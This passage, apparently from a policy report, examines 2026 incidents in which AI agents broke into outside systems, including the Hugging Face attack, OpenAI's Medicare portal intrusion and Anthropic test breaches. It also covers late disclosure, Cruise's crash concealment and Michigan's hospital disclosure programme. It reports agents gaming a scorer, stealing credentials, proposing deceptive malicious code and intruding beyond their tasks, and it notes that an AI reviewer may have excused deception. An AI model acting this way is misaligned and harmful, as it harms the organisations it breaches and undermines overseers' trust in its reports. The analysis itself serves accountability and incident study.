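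The problem was manageable because agents wrote openly in their chains of thought about wanting to trick the scorer. The investigators found no agent that disguised its reasoning for that purpose. They are not sure why, but they note that OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their chains of thought. If a developer trained its models to produce innocent-looking reasoning, future investigators could lose their best way to discover that other records are false.

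Some of the evidence was missing. Restarts of the agents' environments had erased records of an estimated 3 to 4 per cent of their activity. OpenAI's repair of 6 July had wiped the earlier message board, and the investigators saw only one transcript from before then. OpenAI did not copy the later board until 20 July, by which time agents had gained administrator control of the system that hosted it and could have deleted messages. The investigators think such deletions are unlikely because they saw agents try to delete messages and fail.

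### AI models as readers of evidence

Three people could not have read the transcripts themselves. Most were very long, often many millions of tokens. If the average was only 2 million tokens, or roughly 1.5 million words, one transcript would take 100 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Reading 1,300 of them would take one person about 70 working years.

The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. They asked it to search the transcripts for particular kinds of behaviour, rate what it found and write up the best examples. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. In one case it left a large amount of data out of a chart, and in another it reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

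Its errors of judgement were harder to spot. One attacking agent had used stolen login details to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, with a harmless-sounding description. The AI reader that wrote up the episode did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked another AI reader to review the case, it suggested the first had been too harsh, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change. Wijk and colleagues saw no evidence that either reader was lying, but could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had deliberately misled them elsewhere.

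They checked its work in several ways:

- They read many messages and transcript excerpts themselves, including some random ones that no AI model had selected.
- They had the model trace another 100 random messages to their authors in the final collection. It found the exact action that produced 93 of them and failed to identify a likely author for only one.
- They reconstructed the time of each action, then hid known times and tried to predict them. Half of about 139,000 predictions were within 12 seconds, though the worst was about nine hours out. OpenAI also supplied exact times for 20 actions, which agreed to within a few minutes.

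These checks give good reason to trust the coverage and the chronology. The investigators estimated that their agents were responsible for "well over 95%" of board activity. One miss in 100 supports at least about 95%, so "well over" is a slight overstatement.

None of the checks measured how often the AI readers described bad conduct too mildly. People could have judged a random sample of excerpts without seeing the AI reader's opinion, then compared their judgments with it. If they had found no descriptions that were too mild in 60 excerpts, they could have been 95 per cent confident that the rate was below about 5 per cent. This would have taken time, because the excerpts are hard to understand without their context.

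A model from another developer would also have been a useful second reader, because it would be less likely to share GPT-5.6 Sol's sympathies. OpenAI might not have wanted to send confidential transcripts to a competitor, but it could have run an open model on its own machines, as Hugging Face did.

The weakness matters most for the investigators' reassuring finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people, as opposed to the scorer, because a reader that tends to excuse deception is poorly suited to looking for it. The full report includes this warning, but *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a short summary for Redwood's site, repeats the finding without it.

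### What METR had asked for a month earlier

In late July, shortly after OpenAI admitted its part in the break-in, METR had proposed that companies log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it closely. By then, METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions.

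In the proposal, METR asks investigators to establish the scope and character of the misbehaviour and then its root cause, including whether it can be traced to particular training. They would need transcripts and staff to question, and also the ability to run the models involved and analyse their training data. The August investigation met only some of these demands:

| What METR proposed | What happened in August |
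|---|---|
| Identify the models and their instructions | Done: about 95 per cent Internal Model 1 and 5 per cent GPT-5.6 Sol, on ExploitGym tasks |
| Trace the agents' reasoning, concealment and collusion | Done, with preliminary answers |
| Examine the safeguards | Noted that the classifiers were off; their effectiveness was out of scope |
| Find out whether the agents would have done worse | Out of scope |
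| Look for a wider pattern of similar incidents | Out of scope |
| Explain how training produced the behaviour | Out of scope |
| Read transcripts and question staff | About 1,300 transcripts and nine researchers |
| Run the models involved | Only GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Analyse training data | Not part of the investigation |

The investigators did well on the first half of METR's proposal but could hardly begin the second because they did not have Internal Model 1. They could not rerun a task with one thing changed, such as adding an honest way to give up, to see whether the attacks became rarer. They could describe what agents said about their motives but could not test whether it was true. OpenAI had understandably locked the model away as a precaution, but a supervised copy in a sealed environment would have preserved the most important evidence.

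OpenAI gave its own explanation of how training contributed. The investigators did not see its report before publication, and checking it was outside their remit. Although the two reports came out on the same day, METR's is not a confirmation of OpenAI's.

### Access that depends on goodwill

Critics of the arrangement object mainly to its narrow scope. OpenAI chose a period that left out the agents' first message boards in May and their attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. It also limited the investigators to seven questions, and itself added the last, about whether ExploitGym had contributed to the misbehaviour. None of the questions covered OpenAI's response to the incident, so the outside investigators could not ask why on-call staff let a run continue after the alert of 27 June, even though the alert fell within the agreed dates.

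The critics also doubt that a report can be independent if the company under investigation edits it. OpenAI allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' chain of thought, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and the investigators had to paraphrase others. OpenAI also removed some details of how Internal Model 1 was trained. Wijk and colleagues negotiated the wording that describes such gaps, and they state at the front of the report that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. This is a useful safeguard because readers know that the investigators, and not only the company, have judged what is missing.

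METR took no fee, but it needs companies to give it access again, which is a bigger concern than money. The investigators admit they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders, and that this affected "judgment calls" in drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. The admission is unusually frank, but readers cannot tell which passages would otherwise have been harsher.

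The report was independent in some respects, though some critics conclude otherwise. The investigators contradicted OpenAI's early account of the motive and revealed that the company's first selection of transcripts had covered only a minority of the attack. Cotra, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot that might be the last. OpenAI can't have been pleased by all of this, and nobody forced it to publish any of it.

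The investigators reply that OpenAI set a precedent. It let outsiders into an ongoing inquiry, showed them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, invited them back twice and answered their questions during a very busy period. Greenblatt calls this "an excellent precedent for independent investigation of misalignment incidents". The access deserves this praise, since outsiders rarely see such material. But the precedent also lets the company choose the dates and the questions, so another developer could follow it and still keep the most embarrassing part of an incident out of view.

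Critics want an investigator more like the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes and does not need an airline's permission to publish. Legislators would have to give an AI investigator similar powers. Without legislation, companies could still agree on terms with outside investigators before an incident, when nobody yet knows which questions will be awkward.

### METR's work at Anthropic

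METR's investigation of Anthropic's agents, announced in September 2026, covers incidents in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems during tests. As of early December, METR does not appear to have published any findings.

On 5 November, METR published a report on the speed of Anthropic's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* points out that this report is separate from METR's inquiry into the hacking incidents. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping with the work.

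METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, much longer than its six days at OpenAI, and saw data on training and unreleased models. But according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for its conclusions. METR acknowledged that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

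Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. The second reason is a serious one for anyone worried about the pace of AI development.

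OpenAI had little need to redact evidence about training because it had kept the subject out of the investigation, so it would be unfair to conclude that OpenAI is more open than Anthropic. An inquiry into Anthropic's agents that followed METR's proposal would run into the same commercial secrets, because the proposal requires investigators to trace misbehaviour back to training.

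## Organisations told late that AI agents had entered their systems

Hugging Face already knew about the break-in of July 2026 when OpenAI traced it to its own agents, but other organisations did not know that an AI agent had entered their systems. When an organisation doesn't know, the developer alone decides when to tell it, and nobody is pressing the developer for an answer.

The fullest record of such a case comes from Services Australia, the government agency that runs the country's public health insurance scheme, Medicare. One of OpenAI's agents broke into its statistics portal in June 2026, and OpenAI emailed the agency almost 12 weeks later.

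### What the agents reached

OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model, which it never meant to release, without the full safeguards of its public products. One task was to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. When the model could not get the figures from the public side of the Medicare portal, it found a way into the non-public side. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces much of a statement OpenAI published on 28 September. According to the statement, the model ran commands, retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files of its own. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached anyone's medical records.

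This agent broke in while doing a librarian's job, whereas the agents in the Hugging Face incident were being tested on their hacking skills. Developers therefore cannot prevent such incidents by taking special care only with cybersecurity tests. Both the model's conduct and OpenAI's research environment were causes. The environment gave the model live internet access, and nobody noticed what the model did with it. OpenAI has since switched these environments to stored copies of web pages.

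OpenAI's statement covers three other public bodies:

- Victorian Department of Health: agents found an exposed access key and used it to retrieve settings and aggregate survey statistics. OpenAI considers it unclear how much of this the department meant to be accessible.
- New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research: a model used a public mapping tool and received settings, logs and other technical data as well as crime statistics.
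- Australian Institute of Health and Welfare: agents downloaded statistics that appear to have been public. They also tried to get past access controls and failed.

Only the Medicare case was clearly a break-in, but the institute also had good reason to want notice. The agent first tried to access the institute's non-public data and turned to the Medicare portal when that failed. An organisation told of a failed attempt can check whether another attempt would also fail.

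No patients appear to have received notices, and probably none needed one, because the portal held aggregate data. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) reports that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the information "not particularly sensitive" and said it had since become public. His assurance rests partly on OpenAI's records of its model's actions. The government also began a forensic investigation with help from the Australian Signals Directorate, its cyber intelligence agency. OpenAI did not explain in its statement whose accounts the credentials opened, and those account holders would have had the best claim to a warning.

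### How 83 days passed

In November the Australian government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament. They supply most of the times in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which, with press reports, gives this sequence in Australian time:

- 19 June, between about 4 and 5 am: The agent enters the portal. In the United States it is still 18 June, the date that most reports give.
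- 12 August: By now OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident internally.
- 1 September: Sam Altman meets Marles in person, and the breach does not come up.
- 10 September, 2.42 am: OpenAI emails Services Australia.
- 11 September, 2.12 pm: The agency's cybersecurity staff find the email.
- 15 September: They confirm the flaw, and the agency informs the Australian Signals Directorate.
- 19 September: The prime minister's office hears of it.
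- 22 September: OpenAI gives officials a technical briefing.
- 24 September: The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, makes the breach public.
- 28 September: OpenAI publishes an apology and a fuller account.

Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email* uses the figure most people quoted. That figure counts from the American date of the intrusion to the Australian date of the email, but the true interval was just under 83 days. KBIA dates the intrusion to 18 July, which would make the delay seem a month shorter than it was.

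For the first 31 of the 83 days, until it discovered its link to Hugging Face on 20 July, OpenAI apparently wasn't looking for such cases. It then reviewed what Information Age describes as billions of training and test runs and found the Medicare intrusion within about 23 days, which seems reasonable for a search of that size. For the last 29 days, OpenAI knew about the intrusion but did not tell the agency.

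Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, had to explain those 29 days to a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October. Altman did not attend (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). Asked why OpenAI had not gone straight to ministers, Kwon said staff had treated the matter as a technical problem and wanted to talk to their technical counterparts, according to TVN24's *OpenAI przeprasza*, a Polish report relaying the BBC. He conceded that OpenAI's response was "not good enough" and that the company should have informed the affected parties much sooner.

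Kwon's explanation accounts for the choice of address but not for the delay, since a technical message could have gone out on 12 August. It also suggests that OpenAI's staff reported a vulnerability when they should have reported an intrusion. Security researchers who find a flaw in somebody else's website customarily tell the owner quietly and let technicians fix it, but that custom assumes the finder has not already used the flaw to get in and take files. On 5 July, during the events that led to the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had likewise treated its agents' behaviour as a security fault to patch.

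It is unclear whether Altman knew about the breach when he met Marles, 20 days after the security team had recorded it. Either he knew and chose not to mention it, or the news had not reached the top of the company even though it concerned the government he was visiting. Albanese later said Altman had admitted that the company's protocols "were not up to scratch here".

### A notice that was wrong about credentials

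In a five-paragraph email on 10 September, OpenAI described a "security vulnerability", explained in general terms what the model had done, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. It also told the agency that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials.

Eighteen days later, OpenAI's public statement listed credentials among what the model had retrieved. iTnews' *OpenAI agent accessed "credentials" via Medicare data portal* suggested that this might explain the government's alarm. After an intrusion, an agency most urgently needs to know whether credentials were taken, because it can change them within hours, and until it does, anyone who holds them may be able to return. A reader of the September email would have had no reason to hurry to change them. OpenAI may have corrected the error privately before publishing the statement, perhaps at the 22 September briefing,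 but by then the agency had relied on the first version for up to 12 days.

OpenAI used AI to write parts of the email. *Culmea ironiei*, a Romanian report by Antena 3 that relays Guardian Australia, says AI helped OpenAI's legal and security teams with the wording and format, and that people checked the final text and staff sent it. A few days earlier, Kwon had told the committee that he did not think AI had been used but would check. The revelation embarrassed OpenAI, but the report does not link the use of AI to the error about credentials. People with access to the logs approved a false statement, and they are as responsible for it as if they had written every word themselves.

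The choice of inbox drew even more criticism. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* describes it as the address researchers usually use to report potential vulnerabilities, so OpenAI had picked the agency's official channel for such messages. But staff checked the inbox only once a day, and Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible for the agency, said it attracted hoaxes. An email claiming that an experimental AI had broken into Medicare's statistics probably looked like a hoax too. Phoning the agency's head of information security before sending the email would have removed the doubt.

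### What happened after the email arrived

Services Australia was slow too. Staff took about 35 and a half hours to find the email, though a daily check should find an email within 24. They began to test the claim after the weekend and confirmed the flaw on Tuesday. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the country's AI Safety Institute heard only on the ninth day. Gallagher said that until the briefing on 22 September, the government was not confident it knew what the agent had been doing.

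The public did not learn of the breach for another two days. Some of that delay helped the agency close the portal and move the data to more secure systems. The tabled messages also show that government staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before ministers were ready, which is a weaker reason for silence than a security flaw that is still open.

On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, along with six reports, none of which concerned Australia. Tom's Hardware attributes this to the framework's "Slow Track" for cases that affect third parties, which lets OpenAI delay publication for security reasons. Leaving out the Australian case was defensible, because the agency had confirmed the flaw only the day before and publicity might have helped an attacker to find it. But the Slow Track governs when to inform the public, so it does not excuse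 the earlier failure to inform the owner.

When OpenAI did apologise publicly, in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), it wrote that its models had accessed government websites "in ways they were not authorised to". A week later, Kwon told the committee that they had done so in ways they were "not directed to", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*. Kwon's wording is weaker because a model can do something it was not directed to do and still be authorised to do it.

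### What Australia's review concluded

Albanese ordered a rapid review, and on 10 November his government accepted all 18 of its recommendations. The most relevant is that the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to parliament that until now they have told affected organisations at their own discretion, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Both said they would welcome a legal duty. Albanese also announced an AI safety regulator, and his government plans to introduce legislation in 2027.

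The review recommends encouraging reports as well as requiring them. It suggests protections for developers who promptly disclose incidents and near misses, like those American aviation regulators have offered pilots since the 1970s. It also recommends that officials consider a criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a model's harmful conduct. But a company that expects to be prosecuted will have its lawyers read every notice, which will probably make notices later and vaguer unless the law states clearly what protection a prompt report gives.

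The government published the review's recommendations but withheld its findings, according to *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) from Bot Mutiny, a blog that draws on official releases and the Guardian. That was an awkward choice for a review prompted by poor disclosure. A ministerial statement called OpenAI's disclosure "inadequate", but the public cannot read how the reviewers reached that view or what they thought of the government's own nine days. Albanese had wanted to know why Australian agencies failed to detect the intrusion, so Services Australia and the Australian Signals Directorate, which took part in the review, had the same conflict of interest as OpenAI when it investigated itself.

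OpenAI is unlikely to face penalties. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* states that the agent broke no current law, but also that the federal police did not open an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The legality of the intrusion therefore remains untested. The separate inquiry by the parliamentary committee that questioned Kwon does not appear to have reported yet.

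### Anthropic's search of its test records

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic disclosed intrusions by its own models. It had searched its records of past tests, reportedly 141,006 runs, and found that Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations during tests that were mistakenly connected to the internet. Anadolu Agency reported that these tests went back to April, so at least 91 days passed between the earliest one and the disclosure.

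Such cases are too rare for spot checks to find reliably. If six of the 141,006 runs had reached a real organisation, a random sample of 1,000 would have had only about a 4 per cent chance of including any of them.

Both the test set-up and the models' behaviour contributed. The models could not have reached anybody without the mistaken internet connection, but a connection does not make a model attack a company. Anthropic's assessment in September did not settle on a single root cause. Repairing the connection is the easier half of the remedy, and it would not prevent attacks by a model that needs the internet for its ordinary work.

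The models may have had some excuse. If a developer tells a model that it is in a sealed hacking exercise, the model could mistake a real company's server for part of the exercise. Anthropic could check the models' chains of thought for this mistake. OpenAI's agent in the Medicare portal had no such excuse, because nobody had given it a hacking task.

The Straits Times describes the three organisations as unidentified and does not report when Anthropic told them, or whether it told them before publishing. They may not be the only affected parties. Anadolu Agency reported that malicious software released by one of the models ran on 15 systems. The owners of those systems could use a notice to find and remove the software, but they could not have known from a statement about three unnamed organisations that they were affected.

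In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, according to Reuters. An organisation that was reassured by the July statement would want to know whether this incident happened later, fell outside the first search or was missed by it. At the Sydney hearing Dave Orr, who is responsible for Anthropic's safeguards, said the company had also searched hundreds of millions of interaction records for intrusions like the Medicare one and found none in Australian government services. TVN24's account of his testimony does not explain how that search worked, which matters because the first search may have missed the fourth incident.

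### Meta, Google and the dates compared

Meta made its statement in August. Google confirmed in September, after press reports, that its Gemini model had entered outside systems during a test. A Ukrainian news report on the OpenAI breach says that test took place in May and involved three companies. It also calls the case the first known of its kind, but Anthropic's earliest intrusion seems to have happened in April.

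| Case | Event | Discovery | Notice to the affected party | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Medicare portal | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September, by the prime minister |
| OpenAI: three other Australian bodies | June | Mid-August | September, day unknown | 24 September |
| OpenAI: later New South Wales case | Around the end of September | Unknown | Within 48 hours | By 6 October |
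| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | Unknown | Unknown | 30 July |
| Anthropic: fourth incident | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | September |
| Meta | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | August |
| Google: Gemini test | May | Unknown | Unknown | September, after press reports |

Only the Medicare case has a date in every column, in large part because a prime minister was angry and a senator requested documents. The last column is a poor basis for ranking the companies, because a developer that privately warns its victims within a day and tells the public two months later has treated those victims better than one that tells the public first and warns them two months later. The interval that matters most to the victims, from discovery to notice, is missing for Anthropic, Meta and Google.

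Kwon told the committee that the week before, OpenAI had informed the New South Wales government of another intrusion within 48 hours. He credited new monitors that raise an alarm when a model misuses the internet. OpenAI took more than 14 times as long to give notice of the Medicare intrusion after it was in the company's internal records, although a live alarm is easier to act on than an old record.

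### Whether the reasons for waiting hold up

Companies that delay a notice usually say they were checking the facts. A wrong notice can do damage, since it might send an agency's staff after an intruder who was never there or reassure them about a real threat. But OpenAI took 29 days and still got the credentials wrong, so in this case waiting did not make the notice accurate. Kwon said that OpenAI will now notify affected parties even before it fully understands what happened, and work out the rest with them.

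An early notice can be accurate if it claims only what is already known. On 12 August, without another month of analysis, OpenAI could have truthfully written that one of its agents had entered the Medicare portal without permission on 19 June, that the company did not yet know everything the agent had taken, and that the agency should change its credentials and keep its logs. It could also have given the name and phone number of someone to call.

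Protecting evidence is sometimes a good reason for secrecy, particularly when a human attacker might wipe their traces. But when the intruder is the developer's own agent, the developer can stop it, and protecting evidence becomes a reason to tell the victim quickly. Half of the evidence is in the victim's logs, and many organisations delete logs after a fixed period. If an agency kept its logs for 60 days, it would have deleted its record of 19 June on 18 August. A notice on 12 August would have given it time to save the record, but one on 10 September would have come more than three weeks too late.

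Police can also ask a company to keep quiet. None of the accounts of the Medicare case mentions such a request, and the federal police never opened an investigation, so this reason for silence is hard to apply there. If police do ask, the company should be more willing to delay the public announcement than a private warning to the victim, unless the police suspect somebody inside the victim's organisation.

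The weakest reason for the delay is that the flaw needed fixing first. That is a reason to delay a public announcement, but not to delay telling Services Australia, because the flaw was in its portal and only it could fix it. Until the agency knew, anyone else who found the flaw could have used it too, without an account or a password. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said the time between the detection of a flaw and its exploitation had shrunk from about two and a half years to about 10 hours, according to HeadTopics. His figure is probably rough, but 29 days is nearly 70 times as long.

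If OpenAI had told the agency earlier, the agency could have closed the portal in August and changed the credentials. It could also have looked for other intruders, which OpenAI could not do for it. There is no sign that anyone else got in or that the delay did any harm. But OpenAI could not have known that in August, and it left the agency with a risk the agency had no chance to assess.

A developer that searches billions of runs will find many cases like the one at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, where agents mostly downloaded public statistics. If it sends an urgent warning about each one, security staff will soon dismiss the warnings as they do hoaxes. The developer can avoid this by stating how serious and how certain each case is. A routine email would have been enough for the downloads, but the break-in at the Medicare portal warranted a phone call on the day OpenAI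 found it.

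## Concealment at Cruise and disclosure in Michigan's hospitals

The AI laboratories that told organisations late about intrusions by their agents do not yet know what consequences they will face for the delay. The outcomes of two older cases are known. Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned mostly by General Motors (GM), failed to tell regulators the worst fact about a crash in 2023, and little more than a year later GM stopped funding its taxis. The University of Michigan Health System began telling patients about its errors in 2001, and the rate of lawsuits against it fell by almost two-thirds. Neither case proves that candour, or the lack of it, caused the outcome.

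### How the car came to drag a pedestrian

At about 9.30 pm on 2 October 2023, a woman crossing a San Francisco street against the signal stopped in the path of a Nissan. Its driver hit her without braking and fled, and the impact threw her in front of an empty Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped, then drove another 20 feet with her underneath.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators, and Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to find the technical cause. Cruise (2024) published both reports that January, with parts of Exponent's blacked out. Exponent found no broken hardware and no software fault. The car drove on because it misjudged where it had hit her:

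1. The car tracked the woman correctly until the Nissan struck her, then kept losing her. It braked a quarter of a second before impact, because something it could not identify was in the way.
2. To locate a collision, the software checks where it last tracked nearby objects. The car's lidar (laser sensors) could see almost nothing of the woman except a raised leg, bent towards the next lane.
3. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact.
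4. After a frontal impact it would have made an emergency stop. After a side impact its instructions were to pull over into the outermost lane.
5. It was already in that lane, but its map had the lane's edge wrong, so it set off again less than a tenth of a second after stopping.

The car reached 7.7 miles an hour and stopped only because its software treated a difference in wheel speeds as a malfunction. Otherwise it might have driven on for up to 100 feet. One of its cameras had the woman's feet and lower legs in view the whole time.

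Pulling over after a minor collision is a sensible rule, particularly for a company criticised for blocking traffic, but Cruise let the car apply it based on a guess about where the person was. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and investigated before driving on. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), an independent critique by a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, recommends that a car wait briefly for a remote operator after a collision. Cruise's operators connected within five seconds, but the car was already moving by then.

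Koopman also disputes that the first impact was unavoidable. The car had predicted paths for the Nissan and the woman that could have led them to collide, but its software did not account for possible collisions between other road users. Exponent calculated that the car would have avoided hitting her if it had braked 0.78 seconds before contact, just as she landed in the lane, but still concluded that the collision "may not have been avoidable". Cruise omitted this doubt when it announced the findings, writing that the car "unavoidably struck her".

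### What Cruise's staff knew before the meetings

Some of Cruise's contractors had evidence of the dragging on the night of the crash. One at the scene photographed a trail of blood on the road. Remote operators in Arizona saw the car pulling over, and one later described hearing the bumps. Quinn Emanuel found no conclusive evidence that any of this reached Cruise's own employees that night. Meanwhile, senior staff were correcting news reports that blamed their car for the whole accident and left out the Nissan.

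At 3.45 am an engineer wrote in the company's emergency chat channel, which 77 employees had joined, that the car had moved with the woman beneath it. Managers discussed this at meetings at 6.00 and 6.45, and more than 100 employees had heard about it by the time the first official briefing began. According to notes from a meeting to prepare for the federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the deputy general counsel considered this second movement the "biggest issue candidly".

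Yet nobody from Cruise raised it in any of the day's briefings. The company planned to play a 45-second video and answer questions, on the theory that "the video speaks for itself".

| Audience | What Cruise provided on 3 October | How the audience learned of the dragging |
|---|---|---|
| Journalists | A shorter video that ended at the impact | From a city politician, through Forbes, on 6 October |
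| NHTSA | A video that cut out; the full file about three hours later | By watching the file |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Disputed: the full video with interruptions, or one that ended too early | From another government agency |
| City transport, police and fire officials | The full video, played several times without trouble | By noticing the movement and asking |
| California Public Utilities Commission | A phone call that left out the dragging | Cruise sent the full video on 19 October |

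Cruise went beyond omission with journalists. Its press staff were still telling them that the car had stopped completely right after hitting the woman hours after senior members of the team knew that it had moved again. The head of communications argued that Cruise had no obligation to share anything with the press. On 5 October, Forbes asked directly about the dragging, and Cruise decided not to answer because it feared another round of bad coverage.

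### Why playing a video was not disclosure

Cruise's best argument is that it handed over the evidence. It sent NHTSA the full file the day after the crash, which a company trying to hide something would be unlikely to do, and city officials worked out what had happened from the pictures alone.

The DMV officials saw the video on a good connection, as many as six times, while in the other meetings the picture froze or went blank. The video had nine camera views and no sound, and only one view showed the dragging. According to Cruise staff, some DMV officials looked away in shock after the Nissan hit the woman. Cruise's chief legal officer attended the DMV meeting and told Quinn Emanuel that he still didn't know about the dragging when the meeting ended. If the company's top lawyer could miss the dragging, Cruise had no reason to assume that regulators had noticed it.

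Disclosing a fact means making sure the other person knows it. Cruise could have done that in one sentence, without an internet connection: "The car stopped, then drove another 20 feet with her underneath." By waiting for questions, Cruise left regulators to discover what they most needed to know, and took their silence to mean they were satisfied. Some employees recalled a colleague saying after the DMV meeting that they were lucky nobody had asked. This evidence is second-hand, but it suggests that at least one person there knew the regulators hadn't understood what happened.

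The written reports are harder to excuse, because a failed connection can't explain what they left out. NHTSA's form asked for details from before, during and after the crash. A paralegal drafted Cruise's first report, and the deputy general counsel and a communications director had to approve it. Its account ended with the first impact. In the second report, a week later, Cruise said there were no updates. In the third, in November, Cruise added at GM's urging that the car had pulled the woman forward.

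### What the law firm blamed and what it left out

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes of judgement, a lack of coordination, an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and a basic misunderstanding of what a company owes the government and the public. It found that nobody was in charge. Different people attended different meetings, some first saw the full video alongside the officials they were briefing, and managers disbanded the crisis team within a day. The firm did not find that anyone had set out to mislead regulators.

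The inquiry was thorough in some ways. The lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents, interviewed 88 employees and contractors, and quoted embarrassing messages at length. But their clients were Cruise and GM, and they did not interview any regulators, so their account of the disputed DMV meeting rests on one side's memories and records. Cruise also laid off about a quarter of its staff during the inquiry, and some witnesses, including one of the remote operators, afterwards declined to talk or did not reply. Companies investigating a failure should interview witnesses before laying them off.

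Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible. The lawyers' report covers Cruise's communications with regulators, officials and journalists. Their remit did not include safety engineering or what Cruise told the injured woman, who was the person most affected.

A later admission by Cruise casts doubt on the finding about intent. In November 2024, according to the US Department of Justice, Cruise admitted that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. This was the crash report to NHTSA that left out the dragging, an omission Quinn Emanuel had attributed mainly to a misreading of the rules and too little supervision of the paralegal.

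### What the concealment cost

On 24 October 2023 the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver. Cruise then halted its driverless cars everywhere and recalled all 950 for a software change. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned. Fortune (2024) reports that GM replaced nearly all of the management at Cruise and laid off nearly a quarter of Cruise's almost 4,000 employees. Cruise also confirmed that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission were investigating it, according to IoT World Today's *Cruise Under DOJ Investigation Following Published Report on Self-Driving Taxi Accident*.

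The fines were small:

- California Public Utilities Commission: $112,500, up from the $75,000 that Cruise first offered
- NHTSA: $1.5 million
- Department of Justice: $500,000, in an agreement that deferred prosecution

They add up to about $2.1 million. GM had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise by December 2024, when it announced it would stop funding the taxi business and merge the rest into its driver-assistance work.

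Koopman argues that the failure to disclose, more than the crash, eventually forced Cruise to shut down its operations. The DMV's order partly supports him, but it based the suspension on both the omission at the 3 October meeting and the car's dangerous behaviour, so a frank briefing might not have saved the permits. When GM gave up on the taxis, it cited growing competition and the time and money they would need. Cruise certainly lost its regulators' trust and most of its leaders because of the concealment, but it is impossible to tell from one case whether the concealment also ended the business.

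### Michigan's programme and its results

Starting in 2001, the University of Michigan Health System investigated reports that its care had injured patients and told those patients what it found. Richard Boothman, a lawyer who had spent years defending doctors in court, led this new approach. If unreasonable care had caused the injury, the hospital apologised and offered compensation. If the care had been reasonable, the hospital explained why and was prepared to defend its staff in court.

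Suppose one patient gets an infection after a correctly performed operation, and another receives ten times the right dose of a drug. Both get an explanation, but only the second patient gets an admission of fault and an offer of money. Because the hospital sets this rule before anyone is hurt, its staff do not have to decide case by case how honest to be.

*Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia and colleagues, 2010) compared the hospital's record before and after the change, using data from 1995 to 2007. The first two rows are monthly averages per 100,000 patient encounters.

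| Measure | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New claims for compensation | 7.03 | 4.52 | −36% |
| Lawsuits | 2.13 | 0.75 | −65% |
| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years | −30% |

Lawsuits fell more steeply than claims. There were about 30 lawsuits for every 100 claims before the programme and about 17 afterwards, as one would expect if the hospital was settling more disputes before they reached court. Liability costs per encounter fell by about 59 per cent. At least, telling patients about errors did not bring the surge in lawsuits that hospital lawyers had feared.

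The study had no comparison group, so it cannot prove that the programme caused the improvement. Malpractice claims were falling across Michigan in the later years of the study, so some of the decline would probably have happened anyway. If claims everywhere had dropped by a hypothetical 20 per cent, the hospital could have expected 5.62 claims without the programme, and only the further fall to 4.52 could be due to it. The estimated fall in claims is also imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 56 per cent.

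Michigan was also unusual in that it employed its doctors and insured itself, so one organisation could admit an error and pay for it. Elsewhere a doctor, a hospital and two insurers may all have to agree. Boothman was one of the study's authors, which is a reason to want results from other places. A drop in lawsuits is good for patients only if the offers are fair. A hospital could get the same figures by persuading injured people to accept too little, and counting claims would not reveal this.

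### What happened at other hospitals

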